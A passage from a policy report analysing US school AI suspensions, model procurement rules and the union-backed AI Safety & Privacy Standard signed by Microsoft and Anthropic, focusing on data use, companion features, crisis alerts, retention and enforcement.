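No measured effects of either suspension on students had appeared by early December. Three months is a short time, but New York has a worse problem. Officials admitted to Chalkbeat that they had little hard data on how much AI schools were using, so the city will struggle to show what changed after the pause. The coalition could easily end up reporting in April on people's opinions of the policy rather than its effects.

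If more classes apply for New York City's pilots than the city can accept, it could choose among them by lottery, then compare students in the accepted and rejected classes on learning, use of chatbots at home and willingness to talk to a teacher. Los Angeles has no such comparison group because it blocked all students at once. It could still compare the number of self-harm alerts from school devices before and after September, although a drop might mean only that students had moved to their phones.

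The political effects are easier to see. Axios reported in September that candidates for Chicago's school board were lining up to sign a pledge for a three-year moratorium. Houston, by contrast, has agreed with OpenAI to give students and teachers an education version of ChatGPT, according to Tech Policy Press. Houston's students will soon use the kind of general-purpose chatbot that New York blocks in every grade. Neither city has published evidence that would show which policy is right.

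### Conditions for reopening

Los Angeles and New York both need a way to decide which generative AI tools students may use again. Several groups have drafted proposals for this, which differ mainly in who has to provide the evidence.

The campaigners have their own model policy for local districts, the Parabola Center's *Student-First AI Policy*, which the legal non-profit developed with Fairplay and the Critical Internet Studies Institute. A district that adopts it would require independent evidence that a product meets standards for safety, privacy and educational benefit before giving it to students. Shaleen Title, the center's director and another writer of the five-year statement, presented the policy on Boston radio in Wintersmith and Rath (2026), *New sample policy aims to shape rules for AI use in schools*. The center suggests that a district with lower standards should have to justify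 them, and asks whether the district has made its vendor contracts public.

ExcelinEd, an education policy group that favours AI in schools, relies more on the vendor. Its model state law, ExcelinEd's *Guardrails for AI-Powered Educational Tools in K-12 Schools* (2026), would require the vendor of a tutoring chatbot to

- keep auditable records of every student conversation, open to authorised school staff and, on request, to parents;
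- report material safety or privacy incidents to the state and the affected district within 72 hours of discovering them;
- regularly test its own filters, and give districts a yearly summary of the results;
- complete an impact assessment before launch and update it every year.

The records requirement and the 72-hour rule would fill gaps. If Emma's lawyers are right that Google suppresses the chat records of student accounts, a product like that could not comply. But the law lets each state decide how long vendors keep the records and does not define a "material" incident, so a vendor could decide that one missed message about suicide was not material.

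The law's wording on unsafe conversations is also poor. A tool must detect them, redirect the student to "instructional activities" and notify teachers of "repeated violations". A girl who writes once that she wants to hurt herself hasn't violated anything, and redirecting her to schoolwork is the wrong response. The definition of a covered tool excludes software that isn't designed for instruction, tutoring or feedback, so the maker of a general-purpose chatbot could argue that the law doesn't apply.

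The February version left the section on educational benefit blank. Under the October update, vendors would either meet the evidence standards in federal education law or accept contracts that tie payment to students' results. The state could run trials of new tools, with independent reviews and a right for parents to opt out. ExcelinEd would also have the state keep a list of approved tools, so that districts do not each have to vet every product. These changes are a clear improvement, but paying for test scores gives vendors no reason to improve their tools' replies to unhappy students.

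The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* proposes adding safety checks to the purchasing process. Before buying a high-risk system, a district would complete a state checklist that records error rates, subcontractors, who tested the product and whether the tester had a financial interest in the sale. The checklist would end with a declaration that the product is safe or too dangerous for schools. The district would also publish an impact assessment with a two- or three-page summary for parents, and its contract would guarantee a right to an independent audit.

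These terms would have answered most of the open questions about Ed. The memo states as fact that the company behind Ed misused student data. Nobody has established this, but an audit right would have let Los Angeles find out. The memo's main weakness is its definition of high risk, which covers discipline, placement, grading and monitoring of students' mental health. Under that definition, a maths tutor that alerts counsellors to signs of self-harm could face a heavier review than one without that safeguard.

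### Who would test, who would pay and what could pass

| Proposal | Who tests | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| Parabola Center | Someone independent of the vendor | The vendor, which needs the evidence to make a sale |
| ExcelinEd, February | The vendor | The vendor, with the state paying for its own reviews |
| ExcelinEd, October | Independent reviewers, for new tools in the state trial | The state |
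| Federation of American Scientists | Ideally independent evaluators, with state support | The state and the district |

A single district can rarely afford a serious safety test of an AI assistant. Suppose a test costs $50,000, which is an invented but plausible figure. Bend-La Pine pays about $64,000 a year for MagicSchool, so paying for the test by itself would nearly double the district's cost in the first year, and it would need a new test whenever the model changed significantly. If 50 districts shared one test, each would pay $1,000. States are therefore better placed to buy testing. They could charge vendors a fee to cover the cost, as long as the state, not the vendor, picks the tester.

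Few existing products would meet the higher standards. MagicSchool and Khanmigo would probably come close to meeting ExcelinEd's February law, since both keep conversations that staff can read and send alerts. MagicSchool might have to defend its character chatbots, because the law limits "unnecessarily human-like" behaviour. The Federation's checklist would be harder to meet. Khan Academy already publishes its list of subcontractors, but school vendors rarely publish how often their filters miss a warning or raise a false alarm.

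The Parabola Center's demand for independent evidence would rule out almost all AI tools in schools for now. Unlike most of them, the school version of Gemini has had an outside safety test, and Common Sense Media rated it "High Risk". New York's five pilot tools have the city's privacy approval, but that is not a safety test. Fairplay notes that Edia's terms of service disclaim any warranty that its content is accurate or complete. Such clauses are common and don't show that Edia's maths is wrong, but they leave the city to check its accuracy.

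Of the five, Quill probably has the best chance of passing, because students use it for short exercises on a set text and have little room to talk about anything else. A tester could try a large share of what students are likely to type into it. A general-purpose chatbot has to respond safely to whatever a student brings up, so testing it would take far longer and prove less.

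## The teachers' union contract signed by Microsoft and Anthropic

Five days after New York City announced its pause, Microsoft signed a contract with the National Academy for AI Instruction, a teacher-training body that the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) set up in 2025 with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The contract limits what Microsoft may do with students' data and bans companion features in its education products. Anthropic joined in November, but no school, parent or government signed.

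The contract, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), sets out ten principles in 31 pages. Its privacy rules are mostly strict, but its safety rules are much thinner, and the contract may not cover the chatbots students use most.

### Who signed, and how a district adopts the terms

Microsoft president Brad Smith and AFT president Randi Weingarten signed the Standard on 7 September 2026 and announced it two days later with the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), the AFT's New York City branch. Modan reports that Anthropic's agreement took effect on 10 November, the day the unions announced it. AFT (2026) said it would make the protections enforceable in thousands of schools.

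*Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not announced by early December that it was signing, although Weingarten had said in September that OpenAI and Anthropic both "expressed willingness". The unions' announcements do not mention Google, which is not one of the academy's partners. These gaps are large because about three-quarters of students' AI conversations in Securly's data on school devices, described earlier, were with ChatGPT or Gemini. Microsoft's Copilot was in a group of other tools that together made up less than 5%.

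The ten principles bind each company only for customers that have "opted in", so a district must ask for the protections. Each company must have a simple process ready within 90 days through which any American district can do this. The district can then add the terms to its existing contract. Microsoft started offering the terms on 1 November, five weeks before its deadline. Its fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, says districts can add them without renegotiating or renewing anything.

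Gioino reported that Smith said at the launch that the protections would take effect on 1 November for every district, even those that did nothing. The contract he had signed two days earlier does not provide for that. Microsoft may choose to apply the protections to all its school customers, but a district that never added the terms would have trouble enforcing them.

Anthropic's terms apply automatically to its existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026), which is based on the union's press release. But the National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Anthropic has the same opt-in wording as Microsoft's. A district that uses Claude for Teachers should therefore ask Anthropic to confirm in writing that the terms are part of its contract.

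The Standard lasts two years unless both sides renew it, and a company can leave earlier on 60 days' notice without giving a reason. If a company leaves, a district that has put the terms into its own contract should keep them, because that contract is separate. Some duties also continue after the company leaves. The bans on selling student data and training on it continue indefinitely, the company must keep deleting data on request and reporting breaches for a period, and schools get at least 30 days to export their data. A district that relied only on the company's signature would have little claim to the other protections, such as the ban on companion features.

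### Which products are covered

The Standard covers generative AI products "primarily designed and marketed for use by students, educators and administrators" that people log in to under a school's agreement. It excludes general-purpose products for productivity, communication, search or "workplace-assistance", even when a school licenses them.

That exclusion could apply to Copilot, Microsoft's best-known chatbot. In 2025 Microsoft announced that it would open two versions of Copilot to teenage students (THE Journal, *Copilot Chat and Microsoft 365 Copilot to Become Available for Teen Students*, 2025). Copilot Chat answers questions, reads uploaded files and makes images. Microsoft 365 Copilot also works inside Outlook, Teams, PowerPoint and Excel. On an ordinary reading, both are workplace assistants, even when schools license them. Microsoft could still agree to treat the school versions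 as education products, and a district should ask it to.

It is easier to tell whether the Standard covers other Microsoft products. Sparks describes a "learning zone" program that shows teachers what students are doing in real time, which clearly looks like an education product. The contract exempts two public-speaking tools, Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, from its limits on tracking and biometric data, which would be unnecessary if the Standard didn't otherwise cover them. But the contract has no list of covered products, and the space for a product's name and version was blank in the copy signed in September.

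The Standard as written excludes search products, so it would probably not have covered Emma's alleged conversations with AI Mode, the chatbot in Google Search, even if Google had signed.

Anthropic's Claude for Teachers has the opposite problem, because it is clearly an education product but students do not use it. Anthropic offers accounts to educators and school staff (*Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts*). The Standard therefore protects what a teacher types about a student, such as the 12-year-old's description of her parents' divorce that her teacher pasted into Claude.

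The contract does not seem to protect what the girl types to Claude herself through MagicSchool or Khanmigo. It covers educational bodies that license a product from a company that signed. A school that buys MagicSchool licenses it from MagicSchool, which has not signed, even if Anthropic's model writes the replies. Sparks reports that the security rules extend to data processed by outside vendors "like Khanmigo or PowerSchool". The contract does extend them to a signing company's subcontractors, but Khan Academy's published list shows Microsoft and Anthropic processing data for Khan Academy, rather than the reverse.

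The two companies' commitments may therefore cover few of the conversations students have with chatbots. A district can find out by asking each company for a list of covered products, which it can then attach to the contract.

### What a company may do with a student's words

The Standard defines student data broadly to include prompts, the chatbot's answers, patterns of behaviour, device identifiers and anything the product remembers about a student. A company may not use any of this to train, test or improve an AI model, even after removing names, or to create artificial training data. The ban also applies to data the company collected before it signed.

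The only exception is for safety and security. A company may process student data to detect or prevent self-harm, grooming, threats, bullying and cyberattacks. It must use as little data as it can, delete the data when it is no longer needed, and keep records showing that it stayed within the exception.

Suppose the filter misses a 15-year-old who writes, "I won't need to hand this in on Friday." The company could use that message to improve the filter, but not to make the chatbot better at history. It is less clear whether the company could use it to train the chatbot to give a kinder and safer reply next time. The exception allows improvements to a specific "safeguard", which can be part of a larger model, but the contract also requires a narrow reading of the exception. A cautious company would not use the message to train the chatbot's replies. This would protect the student's privacy,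 but the next student might get the same poor answer.

The contract gives the company more room with "telemetry", technical data about how people use a product, with identifying details removed. The company may not train generative models on this data or use it to profile students, but it may use it "to make product improvements". For example, it could learn that students give up on fractions exercises after four messages, and redesign the exercise. That seems harmless, but somebody could still identify students from the data. As described earlier, removing a name often isn't enough to prevent this, and the Standard lets the company judge whether it has removed enough.

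The rules on memory are better. Some chatbots save facts about a user between sessions, so an AI tutor might still have a record in March that a girl's father left in January. The school must be able to switch this feature off. If it stays on, students must be able to see what the product has saved, erase it, and use the product without the memory feature. For younger students, a parent can do this through the school. These controls help reduce emotional dependence as well as protect privacy, since a student can more easily treat a chatbot as a friend when it stores details of their troubles.

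If the law requires parental consent for children under 13 and the company is only a processor, the district must get the consent or turn the product off for those children. The company must provide a way to record who has consented. Microsoft states in the contract that it acts as a processor, so the duty to get consent will normally fall to districts that use its product. This differs from Edmodo's conduct because the duty is set out openly and Microsoft handles the data on the school's instructions. However, the Standard does nothing to help a small district reach several thousand parents.

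### Friendship, and software that acts by itself

A company may not offer students features designed to

- foster emotional attachment or dependency;
- keep them engaged for longer than the learning task needs;
- simulate friendship;
- encourage them to disclose sensitive information.

MagicSchool's Raina, promoted as a "new best friend", would have been unlikely to comply with this clause. A plain assistant that a lonely student talks to every night would comply, because it wasn't designed for that use. California's companion chatbot law is broader here because it depends on what a chatbot can do. The Standard also has no equivalent to England's rule against phrases such as "I think" or England's expectation that products detect signs of dependence.

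The last item on the list could conflict with how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal student. If a student writes that he wants to die, a good chatbot asks whether he is in danger now, which invites him to disclose something very sensitive. The company could reasonably answer that the question is part of the crisis protocol it is expected to have under another clause, but the drafters could have removed the doubt by adding a sentence.

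The contract also covers software that acts on a student's behalf, such as by sending a message, submitting work, changing settings or buying something. Schools must be able to disable all these functions for students. Functions that affect anything outside the company's own systems must be off by default until an administrator turns them on. For example, the chatbot could not email a student's essay to her teacher unless the school had allowed it.

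Safety functions can stay on by default, as long as they take no action of this kind without human review or school-approved controls. An alert to a counselor inside the product should be allowed. An automatic call to a parent or a crisis service at 11 p.m. would probably need the district's approval in advance. That requirement is sensible, given what happened to some of the students Gaggle flagged, but it means a district that wants help to arrive at night has to arrange it beforehand.

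### Who must alert the school

The Standard doesn't require a company to tell a school that a student is in danger. The company must "evaluate risk mitigations", including its crisis protocols, for content about self-harm, suicide, abuse and violence. It doesn't have to publish the results or reach a minimum score.

The contract requires the company to tell the school within 72 hours if a hacker may have obtained a student's chats, but it does not require the company to tell the school if a student describes a suicide plan in those chats. It has spaces for the names and phone numbers of people to contact about privacy and breaches, but none for a person to contact about a student's safety.

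The implementation checklist at the back of the contract calls for the academy's privacy officer to review the crisis protocols before any launch and again every year. The checklist is good, but it covers the academy's own use of the products, and each district has to decide whether to copy it. Under England's standards, by contrast, alerts should reach the designated safeguarding lead.

A district could close this gap with a short clause. The clause might require the company to alert two named people within five minutes of detecting a risk of self-harm, try a third contact if neither responds, and let the district test the system every month. Microsoft and Anthropic might refuse the clause or charge for it. If they refused, the district would at least know that it has to buy its alerts from another company.

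### Deleting chats and keeping them for safety

When the academy itself uses these products, it plans to keep nothing from a session once the user has finished, unless it chooses a longer period for a particular educational purpose. Districts set their own periods, but one that wanted the best privacy might well copy the academy.

Immediate deletion protects the 12-year-old who wrote about her parents' divorce, because hackers can't steal the chat, an administrator can't browse it, and her father can't read it. But it could be dangerous for the 15-year-old who wrote that he wanted to die. If he closed the session at 11:10 p.m., the counselor might have only an alert email the next morning. She could not see whether he had repeated the statement, named a method or said he was afraid to go home, and his parents could not find out what the chatbot had told him. If a student writes at 11 p.m.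 on a Friday, it may be 57 hours before a teacher is back at work at 8 a.m. on Monday.

Immediate deletion also prevents anyone from testing a filter by reading a sample of unflagged chats to see what it missed.

The Standard requires companies to log every access to student data and keep the logs for at least 180 days. These logs show who opened a chat and when, but they need not include the chat itself. A district could have proof that a counselor read the boy's conversation but no way of knowing what it said. A legal hold, an instruction to preserve evidence, prevents deletion only if someone issues it while the chat still exists.

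The safety exception allows the company to keep data for as long as it reasonably needs to investigate a risk to a user. If the system flagged the boy's message and the school's copy then disappeared, the company might hold the only remaining record, and the contract does not require it to offer the school a copy.

After a school orders deletion, the company has up to 180 days to remove the data from its active systems. It also has up to 180 days to delete backups, but the wording doesn't make clear whether that period starts at the same time or afterwards. If it starts afterwards, the company could keep a copy of the boy's chat for almost a year, even if his counselor lost access to it that night.

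For a "zero data retention" service, the contract makes the academy "solely responsible" for keeping any records it needs, and the academy must acknowledge this in writing. A district using such a service would need its own secure archive, which would be another target for hackers.

Once Florida's 30-day minimum for keeping records applies, districts there will not be able to delete records at the end of each session. ExcelinEd's model law would have a similar effect in any state that adopted it.

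A district can get most of the benefit of both by keeping ordinary chats for 30 days, keeping flagged ones until a counselor closes the case, and letting only a few named people open the flagged ones. It would need a longer retention period over the summer holiday unless it switched the chatbot off. The Standard allows all of this because the school controls retention, though it doesn't specifically recommend it.

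### Comparison with an ordinary data privacy agreement

A district that buys software normally signs a data privacy agreement, which sets rules for how the vendor may use student data, how it must protect the data and when it must delete it. These agreements seldom cover how a chatbot behaves. The Standard is meant to be added to them. The comparison below uses vendor terms and state rules described in this report, and Anthropic's current terms for districts.

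| | The Standard | Ordinary terms and state rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training on student data | Banned, with a safety exception | Already banned by MagicSchool's agreements with its AI suppliers and by Anthropic's terms for teachers |
| Deletion | Within 180 days of the school's order | Within 30 days after a district leaves Claude; within 60 days after a MagicSchool contract ends |
| Notice of a breach | 72 hours | 7 days in New York, 30 days in Illinois |
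| Companion features | Banned | Seldom mentioned |
| Software acting for students | Off by default if it has outside effects | Seldom mentioned |
| Alerts about a student in danger | Not required | Depends on the product |

The Standard improves protections on breach notice and chatbot behaviour. Its training terms mainly make existing promises broader and harder to withdraw. Its deletion terms are worse than what at least two vendors already offer. A district need not accept the slower deadline, because the Standard can't reduce any stronger protection in the district's own agreement. But the district should write down which document prevails if the two conflict.

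The Standard is also stricter about the location of data than the clause Los Angeles cited from its contract for Ed, which covered only storage. The Standard requires companies to "maintain" data in North America or the European Union, and according to the checklist, this covers both storage and processing. It would allow two of the three foreign countries that the whistleblower in the Los Angeles case named, Canada and Sweden, but not Japan.

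The contract is weaker on product changes. A company must give notice of important new features and let the school's administrators turn them off, which would have helped Boulder Valley when OpenAI added group chats. But the notice can be an email, a message in an administrator's portal or a post on a website, and a district could miss any of these, as Bend-La Pine missed a newsletter. The checklist refers to "required 30-day notices", although the clause on new features sets no period. A district should set the notice period itself and assign someone to read the notices.

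### What happens after a violation

The agreement's terms are enforceable, but the remedies are ordinary and some are weak. AFT described the agreement more strongly, calling it "iron-clad" and saying it had "real teeth".

A district that has adopted the Standard can end its contract if the company commits a serious violation and fails to fix it. The district can also seek damages, but only those available under its agreement or the law. If the agreement limits the company's liability to a year's fees, the Standard does not remove that limit. The district would also have to show what it had lost. If a company trained a model on 10,000 students' chats, the district might have no financial loss to show, even though the students' privacy had been invaded. A fixed payment for each violation would solve this problem, but the Standard does not include one.

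The academy's main power is to expel a company. It must first give the company a reasonable time to fix the violation, with no fixed limit, and it can't expel the company only because the repair is unfinished if the company is working on it diligently. If the two sides disagree, their senior representatives must meet. An expelled company must stop advertising that it meets the Standard and must report its removal on its public trust page. That could embarrass a company that sells to schools, so it may deter violations better than damages would. In an emergency, such as continuing unlawful use of student data, the academy or a district can go straight to court.

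Contracts normally give companies time to repair a fault, which is often better for schools than losing a product in the middle of a term. A repair period works better for a missing certificate than for a leaked transcript, because a leak cannot be undone. Microsoft already lacks one such certificate because it has not completed an assessment under ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems. It aims to do so by the end of 2027, more than halfway through the two-year agreement.

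The contract gives families less than the announcements implied. Companies must publish a plain-language guide to their products, with answers to common questions, within 90 days of signing. Microsoft's deadline is 6 December 2026. But no outside party may rely on or enforce this section of the contract. A parent who finds an error in the guide can complain, but only the academy can pursue the complaint, through the same process of discussion and repair.

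The companies must also pay for an independent study of how well their products work for different groups of students, including those with disabilities. The academy or a university picks the researchers, and the companies can't influence or delay the results. This is the contract's best provision for outside checking, but it covers only fairness and accessibility. The contract doesn't require an equivalent study of how the chatbots respond to students in distress.

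The contract also protects the union better than it protects schools. If a district or a student sues the academy or the AFT over one of the covered products, the company must take over the defence and pay any damages. The Standard gives districts no such protection, so a school sued over the same product would depend on the terms of its own agreement.

### The union, the companies and the critics

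Weingarten presents the contract as a substitute for laws that neither Congress nor most states have passed. The union has not used it to argue for giving children more AI. In May 2026 she called classroom technology "a huge experiment on kids" and asked for wide restrictions on students' use of it, according to Education Week (2026). She wants no student-facing AI in elementary schools and no companion chatbots for anyone under 16. K-12 Dive reports that she supported the suspensions in New York and Los Angeles. Michael Mulgrew, the UFT's president, told Sparks that trained teachers should examine AI materials before New York considers ending its pause.

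The companies talk mainly about trust. Smith said the agreement needed audits and legal enforcement so that people could have confidence in the technology. According to NJTODAY.NEWS, Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic said its work with schools is possible only if teachers and students trust the company. Both companies also have a commercial reason to sign, because a union-backed standard helps them sell to nervous districts and requires little change where they had already promised most of its terms.

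Fairplay, the group behind the call for a five-year pause, gave the contract a mixed review. In Fairplay's *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026), its director, Josh Golin, praised the limits on data collection and the ban on training. But he said the agreement avoids the most important question, whether students should use these products at school at all. He also objected that it leaves schools to enforce the terms, a job he thinks belongs to regulators. He wants laws that state attorneys general can enforce and that let families sue.

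Golin is right about enforcement. A district the size of Bend-La Pine is unlikely to sue Microsoft, and it may not have anyone who can tell whether Microsoft has broken the terms. His worry that the deal could persuade politicians not to pass laws is harder to assess. The union keeps asking for laws, and Florida approved its rule a week after the Microsoft announcement. His first point criticizes the contract for not addressing whether AI tutors work, but a privacy contract could hardly settle that.

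Criticism from the right has been brief. Educational Freedom Institute's *AFT and Microsoft Reach AI Privacy Agreement for Schools*, from a group that supports school choice, warns that standards influenced by a union could limit districts' flexibility in choosing technology. There is little sign of that so far, because adoption is voluntary and districts can still buy from any vendor. The concern would be more serious if a state made the Standard compulsory. A private agreement between a union and a few large companies would then determine what every school in that state could buy, and small vendors might be unable to afford the required certificates.

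### The companies' money

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic created the academy with the AFT through a five-year partnership worth $23 million, according to Sparks. It aims to train more than 400,000 teachers by 2030. The companies that sign the Standard therefore help fund the body that is supposed to expel them for breaking it.

Microsoft's contribution is part of a $4 billion programme of AI training, research and free tools for education, Fortune (2025) reports. In return for their money, the companies get a chance to make inroads into schools, according to a news report carried by MarketBeat. Weingarten said in that report that she had negotiated sceptically, but nobody else was offering to help. The Spokesman-Review reports that Trevor Griffey, a labour studies lecturer and an officer of an AFT local at the University of California, called such deals a "long-game investment" in turning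 young people into loyal customers.

Some critics think the union has already been too friendly. In July 2026 Weingarten praised Anthropic for committing to the union's principles in Claude for Teachers. A commentary published by the National Education Policy Center mocked her because Anthropic was then encouraging teachers to upload student rosters and attendance data. Anthropic changed that advice in August.

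There is no evidence that the money weakened the contract. The exclusions and the 60-day exit favour the companies, but a union with no financial ties to them might have had to accept the same terms to get them to sign. The AFT has also campaigned for bans that would take customers away from its partners. The whole partnership is worth $4.6 million a year, or about $2.50 for each of the union's 1.8 million members. The AFT could therefore probably manage without it, but the academy, which signed the contract, might not.

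The funding terms would help outsiders judge this. *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a blog compiled for union members, noted in August 2025 that neither the partnership contracts nor a full account of the money was public. The union has since published the full Standard, including the signatures, and could publish the funding contracts the same way.
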